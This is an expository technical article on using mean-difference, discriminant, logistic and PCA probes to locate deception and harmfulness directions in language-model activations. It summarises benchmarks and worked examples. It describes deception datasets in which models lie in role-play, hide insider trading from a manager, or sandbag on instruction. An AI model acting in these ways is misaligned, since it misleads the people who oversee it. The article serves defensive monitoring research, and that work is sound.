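# Choosing supervised dimensionality reduction methods for locating safety-relevant concepts in activations

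## Activations, labels and directions

Supervised dimensionality reduction is a family of statistical methods that replace many measured variables with a few weighted combinations of them, chosen using labels on the examples. Chemists have long used these methods to estimate a substance's concentration from a spectrum with hundreds of wavelengths. AI safety researchers now apply them to the activations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Activations are long lists of numbers that a model computes while it processes text, and they can carry information that never appears in the text it writes. To detect deceptive replies or harmful requests, a researcher can collect a few hundred labelled examples and look for a pattern in the activations that goes with the label.

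*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of studying the inside of a network. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into parts and work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a concept a person has named and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it. Supervised methods belong to the concept-based approach, so their results depend heavily on the labels people supply.

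### From a text to a row of numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, each token has one activation, a vector $h$ of length $d$. The activation usually comes from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the activation as the sum of the token's input embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token) and the outputs of all layers up to and including the chosen one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, has 32 layers and $d$ = 4,096.

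A reply of eighty tokens yields eighty activations at every layer, but the analysis needs only one. The simplest choice is the activation at the last token, which can draw on everything before it. Sadeghi and Becker use this one because they found that it separated their labels better than taking the maximum over tokens. Another common choice is the average over the reply. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared both with a learned weighting of the tokens and found that the best choice depended on where the evidence appeared. In their data on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the replies share a template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging dilutes the difference. Averaging helped with identifying high-stakes conversations, because that judgment depends on the whole conversation. *Did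 you lie?* (2026) instead adds a follow-up question asking whether the model lied and uses the activation at its yes-or-no answer.

Some tokens must be excluded from the training data. Bajwa and Poesio train their deception probes on pairs of texts that differ only in the system prompt (the instruction placed before a conversation), which describes the assistant as honest in one text and deceptive in the other. Activations from the prompt would reveal the label through its vocabulary, so they use only the tokens of the reply. In the high-stakes data, they also drop the chat template's formatting markers, which are identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a training row.

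Repeating the procedure for $n$ texts, with the same layer and pooling each time, gives an $n \times d$ matrix $X$ and a list $y$ of $n$ labels, 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent.

### Directions, scores and AUROC

A direction is a vector $w$ of length one in the same $d$-dimensional space. To score a new text, a researcher extracts its activation and takes the dot product $w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + \dots + w_dh_d$, which measures how far the activation lies along $w$. Because the score is linear, scoring the average activation of a reply gives the same number as averaging the scores of its tokens. The methods differ in how they compute $w$ from $X$ and $y$.

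The usual measure of a direction's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it. Suppose three deceptive replies score 5, 3 and 2, and two honest ones score 4 and 1. The deceptive reply scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Perfect ordering gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that examples without the concept tend to score higher.

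Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy for comparing methods whose scores have different zero points, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. However, AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. A monitor run on many ordinary conversations must raise very few false alarms, so Bajwa and Poesio also report the share of positive examples caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate takes at least a hundred negative examples, and several deception datasets have fewer.

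### Means, covariances and rank

Let $\pi$ be the share of rows with label 1. The class means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations of the rows with and without the concept, and the mean difference is $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$.

The within-class covariance describes how activations vary among examples that share a label. Subtract from each row the mean of its own class, then average the products of every pair of coordinates:

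$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \mu_{y_i})(h_i - \mu_{y_i})^\top$$

The result is a $d \times d$ matrix. For any direction $w$, the quantity $w^\top \Sigma_W w$ is the variance of the scores within the classes, which the label does not explain.

The cross-covariance measures how each coordinate moves together with the label:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \bar h)(y_i - \bar y)^\top$$

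where the bars denote averages over all rows. It has one column per label. With a single 0/1 label the algebra reduces to $C = \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu$, so the cross-covariance points exactly along the mean difference. With several labels it has several columns, which need not point the same way.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, the rank of $\Sigma_W$ is at most $n - 2$, because $n$ rows span at most $n$ directions and subtracting the two class means removes two.

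### Where deception labels come from

Research on deception probes repeatedly uses the same four datasets. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, used them in 2025. The counts in the table come from *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026). Each row of data is one reply and the scenario that led to it. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each reply as honest, deceptive or ambiguous.

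| Dataset | Situation | Honest | Deceptive | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The model plays a character with an opportunity to lie | 59 | 172 | 140 |
| Insider trading report | As a trader, the model reports a trade that used insider information | 194 | 61 | 218 |
| Insider trading confirmation | After the model has hidden that use, someone asks it to confirm there was none | 38 | 84 | 29 |
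| Sandbagging | Instructions tell the model to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others | 375 | 246 | 379 |

Yoo and Skapars drop 766 of the 1,995 replies as ambiguous, which leaves 231, 255, 122 and 621 rows. The dropped replies are probably the hardest for a working monitor to classify.

In a typical role-play example from Bajwa and Poesio, the system prompt tells the model to play a student who has missed a deadline through poor time management and whose teacher grants extensions only for serious reasons. When the teacher asks why the work is late, the student admits to procrastination in the honest reply and claims in the deceptive one that a grandmother needed urgent surgery. Their version of the dataset has an honest and a deceptive reply for each of 371 scenarios, or 742 rows in total. The sandbagging set also varies in size between papers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them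 All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) lists 201 rows for it, while the table lists 1,000. Two papers that report scores under the same dataset name may therefore have used different rows.

The insider trading scenario comes from an experiment in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, received an illegal tip, traded on it and then reported to a fictional manager. The prompt did not directly tell it to lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) disputes the common reading of the result, arguing that a model continuing a story about a dishonest trader need not intend to deceive. The objection is fair, and it limits what a probe can learn from these labels, since GPT-4o judged the model's text without access to what caused the model to write it.

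In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use a more precise label, "knowing falsehoods", which covers only statements that the model believes to be false. They count a belief as established if the preceding text contains clear evidence for it, if the model states it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if training is known to have instilled it. The labels for their 163,016 training transcripts are based mainly on evidence in the text. Using another language model's judgement as the reference, they estimate that 0.74% of these labels are wrong.

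Role-play makes lying harder to define. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By that definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. A definition based on the character's beliefs would label the same statement honest, because the character is sincere.

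Labels can also come from the instruction itself, which makes them easier to obtain. Natarajan and colleagues place the same true statement after an honest or a dishonest system prompt and use the prompt as the label, so the model doesn't lie in either case. Across 2,000 probes that varied in prompt, layer, training facts and choice of tokens, the wording of the prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC.

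A label can also correlate with something other than the concept. For example, honest answers usually follow instructions too. To separate honesty from compliance, von Klinski and colleagues ask a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compare the true but wrongly formatted answer "(13)" with the false but correctly formatted "[11]". A probe that had learned compliance instead of honesty would rate "[11]" as the more honest answer.

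### Labels for harm

Both requests and replies can be harmful, and harmfulness overlaps with related concepts such as high stakes. Bajwa and Poesio use data labelled by stakes. GPT-4o generated pairs of low-stakes and high-stakes situations for training and labelled real conversations for testing. One high-stakes conversation begins with a user asking how to strip a car at the roadside for parts, and its low-stakes counterpart is a request for trivia questions. But the high-stakes training examples also include a plea for help assessing whether a dam will fail, which is urgent but harmless. A direction fitted to these labels tracks stakes, so a researcher who wants to locate harmfulness needs to include urgent but harmless requests among the negative examples.

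### Detecting, changing and describing

Researchers look for directions for three purposes: detection, steering and description. A direction that serves one purpose can fail at another. For detection, the direction has to rank new texts correctly, and it can do so using any signal that reliably accompanies the concept. For steering, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model runs and observe whether its output changes. Adding any direction strongly enough also changes unrelated outputs, so Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at an equal side effect, which they measure as the average shift in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. For description, researchers want to know how the model represents the concept, along how many directions, and whether it uses them. A high AUROC can't answer these questions, because a probe can achieve it using signals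 that are only correlated with the concept.

The best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for steering or describing it. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates. The first equals some noise, plus 1 if the reply is deceptive, and the second equals the same noise alone. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the mean difference is (1, 0), but noise blurs the scores along it. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise and separates the classes perfectly. The best detector therefore points along (1, −1), giving equal weight to a coordinate that deception does not affect. Steering toward deception with this detector would needlessly lower the second coordinate, and reading it as a description would wrongly suggest that deception does so.

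### More columns than rows

The deception sets in the table have between 122 and 621 usable rows. Natarajan and colleagues list sets with 54 to 1,136 rows, and purpose-built collections can reach several thousand. *Telling FIBS* is far outside the usual range. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gives 4,096 columns, and the 70-billion-parameter model gives 8,192.

With the 231 role-play rows, $\Sigma_W$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, roughly nine times as many as there are numbers in $X$. Its rank is at most 229, so the estimated within-class variance is exactly zero in at least 3,867 dimensions. The true variance there is almost certainly not zero, but the sample is too small to show it. Any formula that divides by the within-class variance fails in those dimensions, and many different directions fit the training labels perfectly, some of them by chance. Which direction a method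 returns depends on its built-in preference for large variance, small weights or few components, so two reasonable methods can return quite different directions from the same table.

Activations do not fill their space evenly. A common measure of how many directions matter is the effective dimension, $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the activations and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, it equals $k$. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective dimensionality of its data below 100 in one place and below 200 in another, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. The problem is far easier for a method that can work within the right hundred directions. However, concepts need not lie where the variance is greatest. In the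 same paper's data, true and false statements were intermixed along the directions of highest variance.

### The assumption of linearity

All of this assumes that concepts are roughly linear in activations. This means that when a concept goes from absent to present, the activation shifts by about the same vector whatever the text is about, so a single dot product can measure the change. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of text often separate the classes well, which supports the weaker assumption that some direction works for each dataset. It is much more doubtful that a single direction represents deception across all datasets.

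Ying and colleagues used definitional, factual, logical, fictional and ethical statements, along with several sorts of lying. They fitted a direction to all the data jointly, removed it from the activations and repeated the process. The first five directions were orthogonal to one another, and each classified well across the domains. After removing the directions that several domains share, they still found others that worked in a single domain and were nearly useless elsewhere. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a consistent result, that repeatedly projecting out linear directions removed only part of the deception signal. A probe fitted to one dataset probably blends general and local directions, in proportions that can't be determined from its training score.

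## Mean differences, discriminants and logistic probes

The quickest way to get a direction from labelled activations is to average each class and subtract one mean from the other. The discriminant direction adjusts this difference for variation within classes. Logistic regression, the usual choice for a linear probe, uses a different method but often finds a direction close to the discriminant direction.

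### The mean difference

For a unit vector $w$, the gap between the two classes' average scores is $w \cdot \Delta\mu$. The gap is largest when $w$ points the same way as $\Delta\mu$, so the best direction is $\Delta\mu/\|\Delta\mu\|$, which gives a gap of $\|\Delta\mu\|$. This direction does not depend on how widely the scores scatter around their averages.

The method has no settings and needs no matrix inverse. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) fits such a direction to harmful and benign prompts, and reports that the computation required is proportional to the number of examples times the number of coordinates.

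The mean-difference direction has several names. Marks and Tegmark (2023) call it mass-mean probing in *The Geometry of Truth*, and steering researchers call it contrastive activation addition. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* labels it "LDA" (linear discriminant analysis), although the mean-difference and LDA directions coincide only in special cases. Anyone comparing published results should check whether an "LDA direction" includes the inverse covariance.

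### The discriminant direction

The statistician Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant analysis looks for the direction that maximises

$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma_W w},$$

the squared gap between the average scores divided by the variance of the scores within the classes. Doubling $w$ leaves $J$ unchanged, so only its direction matters.

A change of coordinates turns this into the problem already solved. Let $u = \Sigma_W^{1/2} w$. Then

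$$J = \frac{(u \cdot \Sigma_W^{-1/2}\Delta\mu)^2}{u \cdot u},$$

which is largest when $u$ points along $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\Delta\mu$. Going back to the original coordinates with $w = \Sigma_W^{-1/2}u$ gives

$$w_{\text{LDA}} \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

The discriminant is the mean difference after whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction within a class.

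When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each coordinate's mean difference by its variance. When they are correlated, it also subtracts shared noise. If we add a little independent noise to both coordinates in the earlier shared-noise example, so that the inverse exists, the formula gives almost exactly the best detector, (1, −1).

*Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) derives the same direction from another criterion, the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the square root of the sum of their variances. The two criteria agree when the classes share a covariance matrix. If scores are normally distributed in each class, this standardised gap determines the AUROC, because the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is also normal, and the AUROC is the probability that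 this difference exceeds zero.

Sadeghi and Becker note that no other score achieves a higher AUROC than the discriminant if the activations are Gaussian with a shared covariance. If the classes are also equally common, the best threshold is halfway between the two average scores.

The mean difference and the discriminant point in the same direction when $\Sigma_W$ is a multiple of the identity, meaning that activations vary equally in all directions. They also do so when $\Delta\mu$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_W$, a direction that the matrix scales without turning. Neither condition is likely to hold for a language model's activations, because most of their variance lies in a small share of the dimensions.

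### A worked example

Suppose two Gaussian classes have mean difference $\Delta\mu = (2, 1)$, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, with variances 4 and 0.25. The class means differ more in the first coordinate, but that coordinate is also noisier, with a standard deviation of 2 compared with 0.5 for the second.

For any $w$, the separation between the classes in standard deviations is

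$$d' = \frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_W w}}.$$

The difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of one score, so $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The length of $w$ cancels, so $w$ doesn't need to be normalised.

For the mean difference, $w = (2, 1)$:

- The gap between average scores is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.
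- The within-class variance is 2² × 4 + 1² × 0.25 = 16.25, so the standard deviation is about 4.03.
- The separation is $d'$ = 5/4.03 ≈ 1.24.
- The AUROC is $\Phi(1.24/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(0.877)$ ≈ 0.81.

For the discriminant, $w = (2/4,\ 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)$:

- The gap is 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5.
- The variance is 0.5² × 4 + 4² × 0.25 = 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.24.
- The separation is $d'$ = 5/2.24 ≈ 2.24.
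- The AUROC is $\Phi(2.24/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(1.58)$ ≈ 0.94.

The two directions are about 56 degrees apart. The second coordinate alone has $d'$ = 1/0.5 = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92, which is better than the mean difference does with both coordinates. The mean difference puts most of its weight on the first coordinate because the gap there is larger, and the noise in that coordinate obscures the cleaner signal in the second.

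The discriminant's advantage depends on the covariance staying the same. If the second coordinate's variance rises from 0.25 to 4 in a new dataset while the class means don't change, the discriminant's score variance becomes 1 + 64 = 65. Its AUROC falls to 0.67, while the mean difference's falls only to 0.79. This is a good reason to keep both versions, as Marks and Tegmark do. They use the inverse covariance only for test data from the same distribution as the training data.

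### The family between them

With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix $I$ fixes this and also gives a continuous path between the two directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The formula multiplies the component of $\Delta\mu$ along each eigenvector of $\Sigma_W$ by $1/(e_k + \lambda)$, where $e_k$ is the variance along that eigenvector. When $e_k$ is far above $\lambda$, this is nearly the discriminant's division by $e_k$. Components with variance far below $\lambda$ are all multiplied by about $1/\lambda$, so they keep nearly the same proportions to one another as in the mean difference.

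As $\lambda$ grows without limit, all the factors become equal and $w_\lambda$ becomes the mean difference. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, $w_\lambda$ becomes the discriminant, provided that $\Sigma_W$ has an inverse. (If it doesn't, the limit is a different direction, and often a bad one.) In the worked example, the direction is $(2/(4+\lambda),\ 1/(0.25+\lambda))$ before normalising:

| $\lambda$ | Direction, unit length | $d'$ | AUROC |
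|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (0.12, 0.99) | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 10 | (0.83, 0.56) | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.24 | 0.81 |

Here any positive $\lambda$ makes detection worse, because the example supplies the true covariance. In practice the covariance is estimated, and in a small sample some directions show far less variance than they really have. Dividing by those values gives these directions huge weights. A positive $\lambda$ caps the weights, so the best value on new data is usually above zero but not very large.

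The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations, so Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/d$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. At the layers they study, $\tau$ is about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so $\lambda = 1$ gives almost the mean difference in the Llama model but adds almost no ridge in the Gemma model. In their experiments, detection peaked near $\lambda = \tau$, while steering worked best closer to the mean difference.

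Many papers present the same family as shrinkage, replacing $\Sigma_W$ with $(1-\alpha)\Sigma_W + \alpha\tau I$, a weighted average of the estimated covariance and a spherical one. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ gives the ridge formula with $\lambda = \tau\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so equal weights correspond to $\lambda = \tau$. The Ledoit–Wolf method computes $\alpha$ directly from the data, without a validation set. But it is designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, and the $\alpha$ that does this best may not give the best detector.

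### Logistic regression with a ridge penalty

Logistic regression models the probability of the label directly, as $P(y=1 \mid h) = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)})$, where $b$ is an intercept. Writing the labels as $\tilde y_i = \pm 1$, the ridge version chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-\tilde y_i (w\cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The first term is small when the model gives the correct labels high probability. The second penalizes large weights. This $\lambda$ has a similar effect to the one added to the covariance, but they are different numbers.

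For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the log ratio of the two class densities at $h$ is $\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} h$ plus a constant. This is the linear form that logistic regression assumes, with $w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$. With unlimited data and no penalty, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression therefore return the same direction. Marks and Tegmark apply this standard result to truth probes.

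With a few hundred examples, some direction usually separates the training classes perfectly. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 layers on each of six datasets and found a perfect separator in 152 of the 168 cases. When one exists, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, because doubling the separator's weights always lowers the loss. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the fitted direction approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes. That direction depends on the few examples nearest the boundary, whereas the discriminant depends on every example through the covariance.

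At the other extreme, a very heavy penalty keeps $w$ close to zero, where the loss is nearly linear in $w$, so the solution is approximately $C/\lambda$, where $C$ is the cross-covariance. With a single 0/1 label, $C$ points along the mean difference, so heavily penalised logistic regression returns that direction, which is also one end of the discriminant family.

A finite penalty is probably best for activations, although some theory favors making the penalty as large as possible. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) shows that as the ridge penalty grows, the error bound of a least-squares classifier becomes that of averaging the classes. Averaging beats ridge when the variance is spread fairly evenly over very many directions. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) finds that for equally sized Gaussian clusters, the error approaches the best achievable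 as the penalty grows without limit. But in the same paper's tests of logistic regression on real images, a finite penalty was best. Activations probably behave more like the images, since their variance is far from evenly spread.

Researchers usually choose the penalty by fitting the probe at many values and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples, though many skip this step. The scikit-learn library sets the penalty through a parameter $C$ (unrelated to the cross-covariance), which corresponds to $\lambda = 1/(Cn)$ in the objective above and defaults to $C = 1$. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses this default for its malicious-prompt probes, which is reasonable because it compares evaluation procedures rather than probes.

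### Do they agree on real activations?

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) fits both a logistic and a discriminant direction on each of its datasets, then measures how similar other probes are to each. It uses a cosine weighted by the covariance, so two probes count as similar if they score data similarly. Across eight conditions, the two similarities correlated above 0.99. The datasets were balanced and the classes well separated; according to the paper, the mismatch should be larger on harder tasks.

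A larger mismatch does appear in Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They compared factual with hallucinated answers on three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the nine combinations, the AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| Discriminant with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
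| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, $C$ = 0.001 | 0.952 |

Correcting for the covariance closes about 73% of the gap between the mean difference and the best probe. Lee and colleagues suggest that non-Gaussian structure may explain part of the remaining gap, and normality tests rejected a Gaussian shape for the scores in every condition. The choice of shrinkage could also explain some of it. When they whitened the activations before fitting the penalised probe, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790. This is expected because a heavy penalty in whitened coordinates gives roughly the discriminant with no ridge, which magnifies noise in the low-variance directions.

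The paper's title rests on another result: removing the mean-difference direction from the activations reduced detection to chance (0.499). I would not read much into that for linear probes, since

 the result follows almost from the algebra: with that direction gone the class means coincide, and a linear probe has nothing left to fit. The noise example shows why this doesn't make the signal one-dimensional. Removing its first coordinate leaves only noise, yet the best detector needs both coordinates.

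### RAPTOR: tuning the penalty

Gao and colleagues argue that a probe whose direction will later serve for steering should meet three criteria. It should be accurate, its direction should barely move when the training data change a little, and it should be cheap, because researchers fit one probe per layer, concept and model. Their method, RAPTOR (Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe), is ordinary ridge logistic regression with a careful procedure for setting the penalty:

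1. Standardise each coordinate, using the mean and standard deviation of the training rows only.
2. Fit the probe at 100 penalties, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^4/n$ down to $10^{-2}/n$, where $n$ is the number of training rows.
3. Keep the penalty with the highest accuracy on the validation rows. In a tie, the stronger penalty wins.
4. Refit on the training and validation rows together, lowering $\lambda$ in proportion to the larger number of rows.
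5. Divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to return to the original activation space, then scale the vector to length one.

Standardising already makes part of the discriminant's adjustment for variance. When the penalty is heavy, the first and last steps together divide each coordinate's mean difference by its total variance. In the worked example with balanced classes, the total variances are 5 and 0.5, which gives the direction (0.4, 2) and an AUROC of 0.94, almost the same as the discriminant's. This works in the example because the coordinates are uncorrelated.

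The benchmark covers six instruction-tuned models and six datasets, one each for sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech and three of factual claims. None of the datasets concerns deception. It compares the mean difference, a logistic probe with the penalty fixed at $\lambda = 1/n$ (equivalent to scikit-learn's default), and two more elaborate methods. GCS models a concept as a distribution over directions, and xRFM is a nonlinear predictor. The accuracies below are averages over all 36 combinations of model and dataset, while stability is a median over 18 of them.

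| Method | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy averaged over layers | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6% | 81.9% | 0.90 |
| xRFM | 86.4% | 81.9% | 0.70 |
| GCS | 84.9% | 78.5% | 0.95 |
| Logistic, fixed penalty | 83.6% | 78.3% | 0.81 |
| Mean difference | 82.7% | 74.7% | 0.99 |

Tuning the penalty adds about three points to an otherwise identical probe. The benefit depends on the task. On true and false statements about cities, every method exceeds 97% at its best layer, which leaves little room for improvement. On hate speech, RAPTOR beats the mean difference by five to eight points in all six models. On one set of factual claims, the fixed-penalty probe does worse than the mean difference in all six models, so an untuned logistic probe is not always an improvement over the mean difference.

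Comparing these accuracies slightly favours the fitted probes, because the mean difference uses an unadjusted threshold halfway between the class means. A badly placed threshold lowers accuracy even if the direction ranks examples well. Comparing AUROC instead would separate the effect of the direction from that of the threshold.

Gao and colleagues measured stability by dropping a random 20% of the training and validation data, refitting the probe, repeating this 20 times and averaging the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of resulting directions. The mean difference is the most stable because averaging cancels noise. However, any two runs share about four fifths of their examples, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that directions fitted to separately collected datasets would be that similar.

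In their theory, two probes fitted to independent samples have a cosine of about $a^2/(a^2+s^2)$, where $a$ is the length of each fitted direction's component along the true direction and $s$ is the length of the noise at right angles to it. A stronger penalty shrinks both, so it improves stability only if it shrinks the noise by a larger factor. Stability does not show that a direction is good, since the mean difference scores 0.99 on stability but has the lowest accuracy in the table.

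The mean difference and the fixed-penalty probe are the fastest methods. RAPTOR is slower because it runs 100 fits per layer, but it is still much faster than GCS and xRFM.

One check weakens the case for ranking RAPTOR above xRFM. CounterFact, one of the factual datasets, contains several statements about the same subject, and a random split can put them in both the training and test sets. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about a subject in the same set, RAPTOR's lead over xRFM on CounterFact fell from 1.94 points to 0.01, though RAPTOR still led GCS.

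### A discriminant for harmful prompts at every layer

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) use the discriminant to separate harmful from safe prompts. They fit one direction at every layer, using last-token activations and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, so a new prompt gets one score per layer. From this sequence of scores they compute seven features, such as the final score, the total rise and the first layer at which the score passes a threshold. A neural network with 288 parameters then classifies the prompt from these features.

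They report F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are truly harmful with the share of harmful prompts flagged, and average it over the two classes. Swapping the direction while keeping the rest of the system gave these results on three models:

| Direction at each layer | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
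| Discriminant | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The discriminant scores 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than the mean difference. This gain is small given that the discriminant requires estimating a covariance matrix at every layer, and the paper treats 0.5 points as the smallest statistically significant difference. The table can't establish which direction is better when used alone, because even random directions score 77 to 80. The classifier therefore recovers much of the signal from the sequence of scores whatever the direction, which may hide a larger difference between single directions.

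Regularisation matters far more. With 100 training examples, the system reached an F1 of 79.6 with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and 52.1 with the raw inverse. A mean difference can't fail in this way because it needs no inverse. More surprisingly, the raw inverse also lowered F1 by about 25 points with the full training set. That set has more than 10,000 examples, which should be enough to make a covariance matrix with 4,096 rows invertible, and Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the loss only to instability.

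They also say that Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is particularly useful when data are scarce, but in their results at 100 examples, a fixed ridge of $\lambda = 0.01$ scored 81.7, two points higher than Ledoit–Wolf. Ledoit–Wolf scored higher only with the full training set, by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

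## Principal components and contrast pairs

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. It doesn't use labels, so those directions need not match any particular concept. Researchers often supply the concept through the data instead, by writing pairs of texts that differ only in the concept and subtracting one text's activations from the other's.

### How PCA works

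1. Centre the data by subtracting the average activation $\bar h$ from every row.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^\top$.
3. Find the eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $\Sigma$ and order them by their eigenvalues, $\gamma_1 \ge \gamma_2 \ge \dots$

The scores along a unit vector $w$ have variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. This is largest at the first component, $w = v_1$, where it equals $\gamma_1$. Each later component has the largest variance among directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Centred data with $n$ rows have at most $n - 1$ components with nonzero variance. PCA does not determine the sign of a component, because $v$ and $-v$ have the same variance. A few labels are enough to determine which end corresponds to "deceptive".

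Centring matters because activations don't average to zero. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes each activation as a common part plus a part specific to the text, and notes that the common part dominates cosine similarities unless subtracted. Without centring, the first component would mostly point towards the average activation, which is the same for every text. The mean difference needs no centring because the common part cancels in the subtraction.

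### Why the largest variance need not be the concept

The total covariance splits into two parts:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top.$$

With balanced classes, the concept adds $\|\Delta\mu\|^2/4$ to the variance along the mean difference. If activations varied equally in all directions within a class, this would be enough to make the mean difference the first principal component. In a language model, however, activations also vary with topic, length, style and other differences between texts, so the first component may reflect those instead.

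In the earlier two-feature example, with balanced classes, the covariance is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues of about 5.05 and 0.45. The first component, (0.99, 0.11), is almost the same as the noisy first coordinate. It accounts for 92% of the variance but reaches an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.81 for the mean difference and 0.94 for the discriminant. The second component, (−0.11, 0.99), accounts for 8% of the variance and reaches an AUROC of 0.84.

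Something similar happens in real models. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a linear probe on a model's activations could identify which of two datasets the model had been trained on more recently, but the two classes overlapped completely on the first two principal components. Those components together explained less than 13% of the variance, so the classes might still separate on a later one, such as the third or the tenth. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) looked at the whole spectrum and found that concept directions tend to align with low-variance components, more strongly in later layers. This makes it harder to find a concept by inspecting the top few components.

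### Regression on principal components

Principal component regression uses PCA to shrink the problem and labels to solve it. It keeps the first $m$ components, computes each text's scores along them, and fits an ordinary least-squares regression of the label on those scores. Component scores are uncorrelated, so each coefficient can be computed separately, and the resulting direction is

$$w_m \propto \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{v_k \cdot C}{\gamma_k}\, v_k,$$

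where $C$ is the cross-covariance with the label. In the example, $m = 1$ gives the first component and an AUROC of 0.77. With $m = 2$ nothing has been discarded, and the regression returns the discriminant, with 0.94.

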